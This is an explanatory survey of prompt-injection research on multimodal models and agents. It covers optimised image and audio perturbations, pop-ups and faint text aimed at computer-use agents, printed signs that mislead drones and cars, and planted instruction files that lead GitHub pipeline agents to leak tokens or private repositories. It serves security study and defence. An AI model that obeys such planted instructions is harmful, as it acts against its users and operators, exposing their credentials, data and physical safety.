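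The method builds on soft prompts, which are vectors that developers optimise and add to a model's input to steer its behaviour. An outsider can't normally feed vectors into someone else's model. But the vision encoder turns every image into vectors, so an attacker can optimise an image's pixels until those vectors steer the model as a soft prompt would. Zhang and colleagues optimise the pixels so that the model's answers both describe the picture correctly and follow the meta-instruction.

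They report that their images steered open models about as well as explicit written instructions did, and sometimes better. LLaVA did not answer in the style of Harry Potter when a user asked for it in words, but it did when the request was in the perturbation. They conjecture that the underlying language model had this ability but lost access to it when it was trained to work with images. They also tried faint writing on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, all open models from 2023, but it failed because these models couldn't reliably read even plain black text on white. A perturbation doesn't depend on the model's ability to read, so a model that doesn't follow written instructions in images may still be vulnerable to optimised ones.

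Biasing an agent's answer gains an attacker less than stealing a credential, but it could matter where the agent's judgement feeds a decision. For example, an altered diagram in a proposed change could make an agent's review more favourable, and nothing in the agent's output would look like an attack.

### Changing how the model reads the question

Most attacks on images change what the model takes the picture to show, but the model still answers the user's question. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, try to change the question as well. They call an injection multimodal if it alters both the image and the text, and the model's task changes only because the text did. A cross-modal injection changes the task by altering only the image. For example, if a user asks how many people are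 in a street photograph, the altered photograph makes the model respond as though the user had asked which animal the picture shows.

Their attack, CrossMPI, adds a second term to the loss that acts on hidden states, the intermediate vectors each layer of the model produces. Yang and colleagues first looked for the layers where the model combines the question and the image. They trained a small classifier on each layer's hidden states and then varied the question. In some layers, changing the question's meaning affected the classifier greatly, while rewording it had little effect. In one version of MiniGPT-4, these were layers 13 to 15. The second term pulls the hidden states in such layers towards those the model would have if it received the attacker's own question and picture. A third term suppresses fine-grained noise, which people notice more easily.

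With a cap of 16 levels, the CrossMPI attack succeeded in about 99 per cent of attempts on the model used to compute the perturbation. Across six other open models and three image collections, the average was 66 per cent. That average uses the best source model for each target, which an attacker couldn't identify without testing beforehand. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the user's exact prompt.

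The evidence that the image changed how the models read the question is weaker than these rates suggest. In the main test, the attacker's question was which animal the picture showed, and the intended answer was "sheep". A model that gives this answer may have reinterpreted the question, or the perturbation may simply have made that word likely. The choice of layers also made little difference. On one target model, optimising the middle layers gave 90.2 per cent, the early layers 89.2 and the final layers 87.3. CrossMPI does show that an altered image can override an unchanged question on these models, whatever the internal mechanism.

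### Transfer to closed models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their main models, so attackers can't compute a gradient through them. They can instead optimise an image on open models and submit it to the closed one. This can work because vision encoders learn from similar collections of images and captions, and a change that shifts one encoder's vectors often shifts another's in a similar way. Attackers usually optimise against several encoders at once so that the perturbation doesn't depend on the peculiarities of any one.

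Perturbations often transfer poorly between models. Zhu computed his on a smaller model than the one he attacked, and they did far worse than his faint writing. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, did much better by combining a perturbation with faint writing. They print the target sentence across the middle of the picture at very low contrast, then optimise the whole image on three open encoders of the CLIP type. The optimisation uses no language model and maximises similarity rather than the probability of a response. It brings the encoders' vectors for the altered image closer to their vectors for two targets: the sentence as text, and a picture of the sentence in white letters on black. The writing and the perturbation together stay within 16 levels.

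The tests used 100 images for each of two tasks. In the first, the user asked for a caption and the attacker wanted the model to output a chosen sentence, such as a recommendation to search for a conference. In the second, the user asked a question about the picture and the attacker wanted the model to reply "None of the above".

| Model | Captions: success rate | Captions: average similarity to the target | Questions: success rate |
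| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.34 | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 0.25 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 0.35 | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 0.03 | 2% |

The caption results look stronger than they are. Another language model scored how similar each answer was to the target sentence, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. GPT-4o's answers averaged 0.34 overall, so the successful ones can't have averaged more than about 0.46. Many captions probably mentioned the planted text without repeating it as the attacker intended. In the question task, the similarity scores were close to the success rates, which suggests that successful answers matched the target reply almost exactly. However, that target, "None of the above", is short and a natural reply to a test question.

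The test doesn't explain why Claude resisted. Its encoder may resemble CLIP less than the others do, its image processing may destroy more of the pattern, or its training may make it ignore such text. Ding and colleagues measured which parts of their method mattered on GPT-4o. Success in the caption task fell from 74 to 54 per cent without the faint writing, and to 22 per cent without the picture of the sentence as a target. The perturbation therefore helped most by making the image's vectors resemble those of a written sentence. This fits the finding in *Reading Between the Pixels* that images work better as instructions the closer their vectors are to those of the text.

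None of these outputs was a tool call. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, came closer by attacking an agent that writes recipes from photographs of ingredients and another that writes poems about landscapes. Both agents ran on the open models Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision. The attack, CrossInject, tried to make them do unrelated work, such as editing a text or judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. It simultaneously altered the image, a document or web page that the agent consulted, and the user's own command. This is a multimodal attack by Yang and colleagues' definition, although the paper's title calls it cross-modal.

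With an instruction planted in a local document, the full attack made the agents judge a sentence's sentiment in 84 to 97 per cent of attempts, depending on the agent and model. Without the perturbation in the image, the range was 67 to 78 per cent. An older attack that altered only the image never succeeded. The perturbation therefore strengthened an instruction that the agent had already received as text. Wang and colleagues also tested a small vehicle that had orders to obey traffic rules. When told to drive past a stop sign, it complied in four of ten runs. With an optimised patch on the sign and extra text in the command, it complied in nine of ten.

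These figures are limited evidence about indirect injection because the attack requires altering the user's command, which is part of the trusted input. A stranger who submits a pull request controls its text and images, but not the instructions that the project's maintainers gave the agent.

### Compression, resizing and new versions

Most images are altered before they reach a model. Websites compress them, and the software around the model resizes them, which may disrupt a perturbation because it is a precise pattern. Yang and colleagues tested how such processing affected CrossMPI images computed on one version of MiniGPT-4. The table gives the attack's success rates for photographs from the COCO collection. JPEG is the usual compressed format for photographs. SmoothVLM is a defence that masks random parts of several copies of the image and combines the model's answers.

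| Target model | No processing | Random resizing and padding | JPEG compression | SmoothVLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2), used to compute the images | 100% | 14% | 13% | 0% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna) | 90% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| InstructBLIP | 91% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| BLIP-2 | 96% | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| BLIVA | 91% | 22% | 11% | 1% |

Random resizing cut every success rate here by at least 69 percentage points, although Yang and colleagues describe it as limited protection. On the other two image collections, between 13 and 39 per cent of attempts still succeeded after resizing, and between 7 and 25 per cent after compression. The images were fragile even though the optimisation had included scaled, rotated, blurred and noisy copies to make them more robust. It had not included JPEG compression, so an attacker who expected compression might succeed more often.

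Random noise has a similar effect. When Shao and colleagues added a little noise to their perturbed images, LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate fell from over 90 per cent to almost zero. The noise also cut the model's accuracy on ordinary images from 92 to about 80 per cent, so a company that added it to every upload as protection would get worse answers.

Some perturbations survive image processing better. Blurring the images in the CrossInject test lowered success by only about 3 percentage points on average, whereas removing the perturbation lowered it by 6 to 28 points, so most of the pattern's effect seems to have survived the blur. The images that Ding and colleagues made also worked after whatever processing OpenAI and Google apply to uploads. Both attacks may be sturdier because they target the vectors of several encoders instead of one model's exact output, and because they allow 16 levels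 of change.

An attack can also fail when the model is updated. Perturbations that Yang and colleagues computed on Qwen2-VL succeeded on its successor, Qwen2.5-VL, in only 13 to 29 per cent of attempts. Ding and colleagues computed their images without reference to any commercial model, so their results on GPT-4o and GPT-5 allow a rough comparison between an older and a newer release. GPT-5 followed the images less often, by 21 points for captions and 24 for questions. Neither comparison suggests that an update removes the weakness, and an attacker can recompute the image when a new open model appears. But an image that an attacker leaves in a repository may no longer work a year later.

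### Protecting private photographs

Shao and colleagues developed their version to stop people from using open models to extract names, locations and other private details from photographs at scale. The owner runs a tool called ImageProtector on a picture before posting it. If someone later asks a model about the picture, the model declines to answer.

On six open models, the protected images produced refusals 95 per cent of the time when the owner had guessed the exact question and 86 per cent when the tool had prepared for general questions. A single perturbation optimised for three models at once produced refusal rates of 90, 80 and 80 per cent, though the test used only ten images. In a long conversation that repeated the same question, the refusal rate for images protected against general questions fell to about 70 per cent.

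The fragility of these alterations is a problem for the owner as well as for an attacker. Someone collecting photographs can add noise, if they accept somewhat less accurate answers, or wait for a model that the tool didn't anticipate, and the owner can't withdraw a picture that is already online. The tool also needs access to a model's weights, so its protection against closed services is untested. It makes cheap mass analysis with known open models harder, but a determined person could probably get round it.

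### Sound

A sound recording is also a long list of numbers, which an attacker can optimise much like pixels. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that take in speech directly. Some of these models first convert sound into tokens from a fixed list, and a gradient can't pass through that step, so the attack estimates the gradient by sampling. As with the sample questions for images, it optimises over many user contexts so that the recording works in conversations the attacker hasn't seen. It also makes the changes resemble natural reverberation. The attacker needs to control only the audio data, which could be a recording that someone else plays to the model.

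Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, study an attacker who is near the user instead. While the user talks to an agent on a phone, the attacker plays a spoken instruction. The attacker can't see the model's weights or system prompt, control the user's speech or time the sound perfectly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary signal processing, without gradients, to make the instruction inaudible, to distort it until it sounded like noise, or to put it in a form the user might not follow, such as a foreign language.

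They mixed such instructions digitally with ordinary requests and played the results to 11 models in a sandbox with mock tools. An attempt counted as a success if another language model judged that the response and tool calls followed the attacker's instruction. Averaged over ten kinds of alteration, success ranged from 27 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69 per cent for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-4o's audio model at 50 per cent. Success varied even more with the kind of alteration. Across all models, instructions on an ultrasonic carrier succeeded 82 per cent of the time, foreign speech 72 per cent and whispers 6 per cent.

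Flash-Lite's low rate is not evidence of good security. Without any attack, it carried out only 42 per cent of ordinary requests correctly, compared with 93 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, so it probably missed many of the attacker's instructions for the same reason that it missed the user's. Under attack, Gemini 3 Pro completed the user's request only 41 per cent of the time, so a user might notice that something had gone wrong even without hearing the attacker's instruction.

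Liu and colleagues also played the sounds through loudspeakers. At half a metre, the average success rate was 69 per cent when the speaker faced the device and 28 per cent when it stood at a right angle. In a study with 20 volunteers from their own laboratory, inaudible instructions succeeded about 60 per cent of the time on a commercial phone, and participants seldom noticed them. Playing the inaudible instructions required a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic speaker. In a separate demonstration on the same kind of phone, the agent texted the user's live location to the attacker.

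One proposed defence separates the voices in a recording, checks whether they belong to the same speaker and blocks the request if a second voice appears to give an instruction. It reduced the success of ultrasonic instructions from 82 to 34 per cent and of high-frequency ones from 71 to 2 per cent. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5 per cent of harmless requests in traffic noise or a park, but 14 per cent in a cafeteria and 35 per cent in a meeting.

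An agent on a pipeline's runner has no microphone, so an attacker cannot reach it by playing sound nearby. But a recording could reach it if a project lets the agent process audio or video that strangers attach to bug reports. The attack by Chen and colleagues is the more relevant of the two here, because it works through the recording itself.

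## Agents that act on what they see

A computer-use agent acts directly on what it sees, whereas a chatbot that misreads an image gives a wrong answer that its user may notice before acting on it. The agent's harness takes a screenshot, the model chooses a click or keystroke, the harness performs it, and the cycle repeats with a new screenshot. Anything an outsider can get onto the screen, such as an advert, an email or a product photo, becomes part of the input the model uses to choose its next action.

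### A harmless example

Suppose a user asks an agent for a library's Sunday opening hours. The harness opens the library's website, takes a screenshot and shrinks it to a size the model accepts. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) defines the model's next step as a = f(p, r(s), H), where p is the user's request, s is the screenshot, r is the resizing and H is the list of actions the agent has already taken. The action a is a short text that names an operation and a position, such as a click 412 pixels from the left and 88 from the top. The harness turns this text into a mouse click, which opens a page called "Visit us". The next screenshot shows the opening hours, and the agent reports them.

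Suppose the page carries an advert containing a request for AI assistants to look at some photographs of otters first. The user's request p hasn't changed, but s now includes the advert. If the model outputs the advert's position, the harness clicks there, because clicking is a permitted action. The next screenshot shows otters, and H lists the click with no sign that the user didn't want it. If the agent then goes back and finds the opening hours, the user gets the right answer and never learns that the agent clicked the advert.

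The advert could have had less effect than this. The model might only mention the instruction, perhaps to warn the user, or it might try to click the advert but miss, or get stuck on the next page. Many studies count any of these outcomes as a successful attack, along with completing what the advert asked for, although only a completed or partly completed action changes anything outside the conversation. *AgentHijack* (2026) similarly separates the model's output, the harness's conversion of that output into a command, and the command's execution.

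### Pop-ups

In the first large test of this kind, *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) placed pop-ups on the screens of agents working through 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks. Each pop-up combined a phrase about the user's request with an instruction to click. The agents ran on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on average they clicked a pop-up in 86 per cent of the steps in which one appeared.

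That figure is a share of steps, so it includes every repeated click by an agent on the same pop-up. The harness ignored these clicks, but they still used up each agent's limited steps, and with pop-ups on the screen no model finished more than 10 per cent of the desktop tasks.

The pop-ups' success depended heavily on the attacker knowing what the user had asked for, which an advertiser normally wouldn't. When a model guessed the request from the screen instead, the click rate fell from 93 to 54 per cent for a desktop agent that saw only screenshots, and from 62 to 8 per cent for a web agent. Labelling the pop-up as an advertisement reduced clicks less, and the agents still clicked it more than half the time.

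The models in that test are now old, but later ones also click in the wrong place. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) describes an attack that adds decoy icons to a screen to draw the agent's click away from the right button. The attack uses no written instructions, and it misled models including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### From a click to a finished task

In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) recorded separately whether an agent attempted a planted job and whether it completed it. They built working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client, and planted instructions in pop-ups, messages and emails. The jobs in the 306 cases included finding a file of bank details on the user's computer and copying its contents into a form. A person would easily notice most of these instructions, but the researchers assumed that the user had handed over the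 task and wasn't watching. Three language models read the record of each run and voted on both questions. Their verdicts matched human labels 98 per cent of the time for attempts and 95 per cent for completions.

The table shows four of the eight agents. The first figure in each cell is the share of cases attempted and the second is the share completed.

| Agent | Amazon | BBC News | Messaging | Email |
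| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, whole computer | 6% / 4% | 1% / 0% | 54% / 51% | 46% / 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, whole computer | 48% / 32% | 19% / 17% | 59% / 46% | 39% / 37% |
| GPT-4o, browser only | 100% / 88% | 95% / 49% | 67% / 60% | 45% / 40% |
| GPT-5, browser only | 100% / 97% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 77% | 57% / 50% |

On the BBC copy, GPT-4o attempted nearly every planted job but completed only about half. Counting only attempts would have made it look almost as exposed as GPT-5. UI-TARS followed the instructions but wasn't capable enough to finish the jobs. Low completion rates can therefore come from a lack of skill, and that protection disappears as models improve.

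As a browser-only agent, Sonnet 3.7 attempted every case on the Amazon copy, compared with 48 per cent when it controlled the whole computer. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to defences in Anthropic's computer-use system. That may be right, but the two kinds of agent faced different test cases. The browser agents could also read the planted text in the page's code, so their rates don't measure vision alone.

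Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted job in 97 per cent of cases when the user's task was to reply to emails, but in only 17 per cent when it was to summarise them. Replying normally involves sending a message, so a planted request to send something fits that task but stands out in a summary. Context may also explain why Sonnet 3.5 recognised about two-thirds of the BBC pop-ups as attacks but fewer than 16 per cent of the planted emails. A pop-up requesting files is unusual on a news site, whereas requests are common in emails.

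### Newer models and persistent attackers

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reran the VPI-Bench pop-ups on a browser agent using Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Without any defence, the agent attempted the planted task in 99 per cent of runs and completed it in 35 per cent. Adding written warnings to the agent's instructions barely changed either figure. Under the same defences, the paper's own attack pages did better than the pop-ups in most cases, with completion rates between 16 and 89 per cent depending on the defence. A defence that looks adequate against one set of pop-ups may therefore fail against more carefully designed pages.

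*BrowseSafe++* (2026) covers more capable models. The researchers gave seven browser agents 1,024 tasks containing planted instructions, then let an automated attacker revise each instruction until it worked, up to 64 times. The original wording succeeded on at most 4 per cent of tasks. The table shows the results after revision, grouped by whether the attacker wanted to change the agent's answer or something in the application.

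| Model | All tasks | Change the answer | Change the application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 97% | 84% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were much easier to push into a wrong answer than a wrong action. Estimates of the risk from agents that control software should therefore use the last column. These rates don't distinguish between instructions in images and instructions in text.

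*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports much lower rates from a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models in tool-use, coding and computer-use settings. An attempt succeeded only if it caused a harmful action and kept it hidden from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent across the models, but these rates are per attempt, whereas *BrowseSafe++* counts a task as lost if any of up to 64 attempts works. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts would be 1 − 0.995⁶⁴, or about 27 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures, but the calculation shows how a low rate per attempt can go with a high rate per task.

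### Screens that look normal

In October 2025 the browser company Brave reported an attack on Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has a built-in assistant, and users can take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an image with instructions in faint blue on a yellow background. A person could hardly see the words, but when the user took a screenshot, Comet read them and treated them as commands to use its browser tools. Comet's code isn't public, so the researchers couldn't tell whether separate text-recognition software or the model itself had read the words.

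They also tested Fellou, another AI browser. It somewhat resisted hidden text but followed visible instructions on a page as soon as the user asked it to go there, even if the user hadn't asked it to read or summarise the page.

Brave told Perplexity about the flaw on 1 October and published the details on 21 October. It had reported the Fellou problem in August. The post includes no reply from either company. Brave delayed publishing a flaw in Opera's Neon browser at Opera's request. The post contains demonstrations but no success rates, and it comes from a company that makes a competing browser.

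Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data. Chaikin and Sahib also explain that this protection doesn't help here, because an assistant works across websites with the user's own logins. Text on a discussion forum can therefore lead it to act in the user's email or cloud storage.

The EnvInjection attack perturbs a web page's pixels instead of adding faint text, which a filter could look for. A computer adjusts a page's colours to suit its monitor before the screenshot is taken, and perturbations that ignored this adjustment never worked. Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate the adjustment, and their attack then succeeded 96 to 97.5 per cent of the time on five open models.

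An attack counted as successful if the model wrote out the exact click the attacker wanted, at a randomly chosen point on the screen. No harness carried out a longer task, so the result measures an attempted action at most. The attacker also needs the model's weights and control over the page's source code, so the attack suits someone who runs or has broken into a website, but not someone who can only post a comment on it.

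Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, used an image patch covering only about a seventh of the screen to attack agents running on Llama 3.2 Vision in a Windows test environment. They put the patch in a desktop wallpaper or in a picture on a social media post. The harness in this system runs short programs that the model writes, so the researchers optimised the patch to make the model write a particular harmful program. One program exhausted the computer's memory and another opened a pornographic website.

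A patch optimised for one user request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair. With other requests on the same screenshot, it worked between 31 and 100 per cent of the time, and on different screenshots it never worked. Patches optimised over 12 requests and 12 screenshots together also worked on requests and screenshots not used in the optimisation. They succeeded every time when the model always chose the most likely next token, and 75 to 90 per cent of the time when its output was more random. In a more realistic test, the agent had to open a browser and find the social media site before it reached the patch, and success on new screens fell to between 38 and 67 per cent.

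Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model's text exactly matched the harmful program. The harness runs such text directly, so little can prevent the harm once the model has written it, unlike in a VPI-Bench job with many steps. The main obstacle for an attacker is that a patch may not work on a model it wasn't optimised for. One optimised for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision failed on a fourth. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that perturbed images can now transfer to closed models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but making an agent write an exact program is harder than changing what a model sees in a picture.

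### Signs in the street

Outsiders can inject prompts through a camera as well as through a screenshot. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used printed signs to mislead models that make decisions for drones and vehicles. Their attacker can't touch the vehicle or its software, but knows the model's instructions and can test signs on the same model beforehand. To design the signs, a language model proposes short phrases, and an optimiser then chooses among phrases and colours. Schneier drew attention to the work in February 2026 in *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs*.

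The researchers tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a small open model, on three jobs: choosing a safe roof for an emergency landing, finding a particular police car from the air, and deciding how a car should drive. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer on images the optimiser had not used.

| Job | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
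| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

InternVL2.5 often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, so its 51 per cent in the driving test includes many errors that the sign didn't cause. A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. For GPT-4o's landing decisions, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 26 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for signs with poor wording in optimised colours.

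All these rates count answers to still images. The researchers also printed signs and photographed them from a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its path. GPT-4o told the car to drive on for 88 per cent of the photographs when the sign was on the other vehicle and 93 per cent when it stood to the side, compared with 4 per cent without a sign. In one explanation, the model noted that the car might crash but told it to proceed because of the sign. Only the landing test, run in a flight simulator, carried out the model's decisions. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of runs when that roof had a sign.

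### Consoles, dashboards and tickets

Engineers manage much of their infrastructure through web pages, such as cloud consoles where they start servers, change permissions and view stored data, and dashboards that show how a service is running. An agent that can use a browser can use these pages too. None of the experiments above used a cloud console, dashboard or ticketing system, so what follows is inference from tests on other screens.

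Outsiders can write to parts of these pages. A customer can attach a screenshot to a support ticket, and a dashboard may show usernames or file names that strangers chose. Text in logs and alerts can also reach an agent through its tools, without a screen. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five phone agents and found that an attack's success depended more on the application and the attacker's intended action than on the model. Attacks worked at least 30 per cent of the time in applications such as Amazon and Facebook, where other people's content fills much of the screen, and less often in chat and media applications. If that pattern holds here, a ticket queue would be riskier than a settings page that only administrators can edit.

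The agent's task probably matters as well. If the email result carries over, an agent that has to resolve tickets would be much more likely than one that summarises them to follow a planted request, because changing permissions or restarting a server can be a normal way to resolve a ticket. The resolving agent also needs a login that allows those changes.

The *BrowseSafe++* results give some reason to expect fewer completed actions than wrong answers, at least from the more resistant models. A console may also require several steps and a confirmation before it deletes anything. But a planted task can do damage without being completed. In VPI-Bench, some agents uploaded a file and then failed to delete the original as instructed. Similarly, an agent in a cloud account could make a private database public and then get stuck before copying it. A test that counted only completed tasks would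 record this as a failed attack, although anyone could now read the database.

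## How outside contributions reach a pipeline agent's credentials

On GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running pipelines, the event that starts a run largely determines which credentials are on the runner while an agent reads a stranger's pull request. The agent's harness determines whether any of the stranger's files are treated as instructions.

### An automated review, step by step

Suppose a stranger submits a correction to the name of a month in a small date-formatting library. The maintainers have set up an agent to review every change. A workflow file lists the events that start a run and the steps the runner carries out.

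1. The stranger makes a fork, which is their own copy of the repository, and opens a pull request from it. They need no permission to change the original.
2. The pull request matches a trigger in the workflow file, so GitHub starts a runner. The run receives an access token for the repository, called GITHUB_TOKEN, and any other secrets the trigger allows.
3. A checkout step copies code onto the runner. By default, it also leaves the token in a settings file there so that later steps can use it.
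4. The harness starts and loads the project's agent instruction file, if it finds one among the copied files.
5. The workflow assembles the agent's task from the maintainers' request and material such as the pull request's title, description and changed lines.
6. The agent reads the change, perhaps opens other files or runs commands, and uses the token to post its review as a comment.

Here the agent comments that the month is now spelled correctly, and a maintainer merges the change. The GITHUB_TOKEN expires when the job ends, so a thief would have to use it before then. The project's API key for the model usually works until someone replaces it.

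Microsoft (2026) describes setups in which the reviewing agent can not only comment but also modify files, create commits (recorded changes to the code) and open further pull requests from the runner. Many agents on GitHub also start in response to events that any account can trigger, such as opening an issue (a bug report or request), according to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026).

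Pipeline agents are common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini equivalent. These counts don't show how each project configured its agent. Some agents may start only when a maintainer asks, so the number that strangers can trigger is probably smaller.

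### What each trigger exposes

A workflow can respond to a pull request through either of two triggers, pull_request and pull_request_target. The table, based on GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, shows what each one exposes when the pull request comes from a fork.

| | pull_request | pull_request_target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workflow file that runs | The version in the proposed change | The version on the project's default branch |
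| Code that checkout copies by default | The project with the change merged in | The default branch, without the change |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | Read-only | Can have write access |
| Other secrets | None | Those of the repository and its organisation |

When a pull request from an outside contributor triggers a workflow through `pull_request`, the contributor controls both the code and the workflow file. They could rewrite the workflow to print every secret, so GitHub doesn't give the run any. With `pull_request_target`, the maintainers control the workflow file, and by default the runner doesn't receive the contributor's code. GitHub can therefore give the run secrets, which it may need for jobs such as labelling pull requests or posting the result of a check.

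This protection fails if the maintainers override the default and have a pull_request_target run fetch the stranger's code and then build or test it. A test can contain any command, which would then run with access to the project's secrets. GitHub calls this a "pwn request" and names it as the cause of several supply-chain attacks, in which attackers reach a program's users by compromising something that went into it. Other triggers, such as a comment on an issue, carry the same risk because the workflows they start also have access to secrets and can fetch a stranger's code.

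A team can reserve certain secrets for runs on particular branches. Under the rules in GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), however, a pull_request_target run counts as a run on the default branch, so it may qualify for secrets that the team reserved for its own merged code.

In June, GitHub changed its standard checkout step to refuse by default to copy a fork's code in a pull_request_target run (GitHub, 2026). Maintainers can turn the refusal off, and it doesn't cover workflows that fetch the code another way or runs that start from comments. GitHub also announced that from December 2 it would block the trigger altogether in public repositories, unless a project's policy allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Private repositories keep the old behaviour.

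These measures are mainly meant to keep a stranger's code away from secrets. But text can change what an agent does even if nobody runs the stranger's code. An agent that starts when someone opens an issue needs no code from a fork, and the block on pull_request_target doesn't affect it.

### Two routes into the agent's context

A stranger can put an instruction in the title, description or comments of a pull request or issue, and the workflow then copies this text into the agent's task. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) lists other sources of text for the task, including logs, changed lines and the output of earlier steps. The model receives text from a description as user content, which has less authority than instructions from the operator (the people who run the agent). Newer models increasingly refuse suspicious requests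 in such text.

A stranger can also add an agent instruction file to the pull request. In the date library, this could be a new AGENTS.md submitted with the corrected month. If the workflow copies the proposed version of the project onto the runner, the harness finds the file where the maintainers would have put their own and loads it as their guidance before the review begins. The contributor has then given instructions to the agent reviewing their pull request, before anyone has approved or merged the file.

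Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in a description, but this is harder to do for instruction files. These files tell the agent how a project works, so an agent that ignored them would be less useful. Once the harness has loaded a stranger's file as operator guidance, the model has no reliable sign that the maintainers didn't write it, and the only other evidence is whether the instructions themselves look wrong.

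The instruction files named so far are all Markdown (plain text with simple formatting), but harnesses increasingly load other kinds of file. Google's harness can load custom commands from a repository, and Anthropic's supports custom tools written as code. Isbarov and colleagues consider these possible further attack routes but did not test them.

### GitInject's live tests

GitInject, a program that Isbarov and colleagues released in June 2026 and later revised, tests attacks on real GitHub workflows. For each run, it creates a temporary public repository with a workflow, source files and the necessary secrets. It then opens a pull request or issue containing the attack, waits for GitHub to run the workflow, checks the outcome and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for every model call. They reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google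 before releasing the attacks.

They tested eleven attack scenarios on agents from four providers: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini, and Cline, an open-source coding agent, which ran on OpenAI models in these tests. Six of the scenarios are versions of two attacks, each adapted to the instruction files of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One attack steals a credential, and the other makes the agent overlook a security flaw in the change under review.

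The researchers ran each scenario five times on every model they tried it with. If a successful attack would leave a trace, such as a token in a public comment, they used software to check the repository for it. A missed security flaw leaves no such trace, so they used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge those reviews and checked each verdict by hand.

The table counts attacks, not runs. The file column covers the theft and the overlooked flaw. The text column covers attacks with the same two goals, made through a pull request's description. For Claude and Gemini, that column also includes two attacks made through issues, one to steal a token and one to list the owner's private repositories.

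| Model | Attacks that worked through text | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| claude-opus-4-7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| gemini-3-flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
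| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack through text, but four of those six followed both instruction files. The effect of the route is clearest in an attempt to steal Google's API key. On each of the three Gemini models, the attempt failed in all five runs when the instruction was in a pull request's description and succeeded in all five when the same instruction was in GEMINI.md.

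The model matters too, because claude-opus-4-7 and gpt-5.4 resisted the file attacks that worked on older models from the same companies. Google's most capable model in the test, gemini-3.1-pro-preview, followed the instructions in both files. It's unclear from the results whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer models resisted because of greater ability, different training or different standing instructions. Two attacks per model are too few to show a trend, so a project can't count on its next model upgrade to solve the problem.

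The table leaves out Cline, although the researchers tried the same two issue attacks on it. Its workflow started whenever anyone mentioned the agent in a comment, without checking who they were. A request in an issue led gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to post a list of the owner's private repositories where anyone who could read the issue could see it. An attempt to steal a token from the same agent failed.

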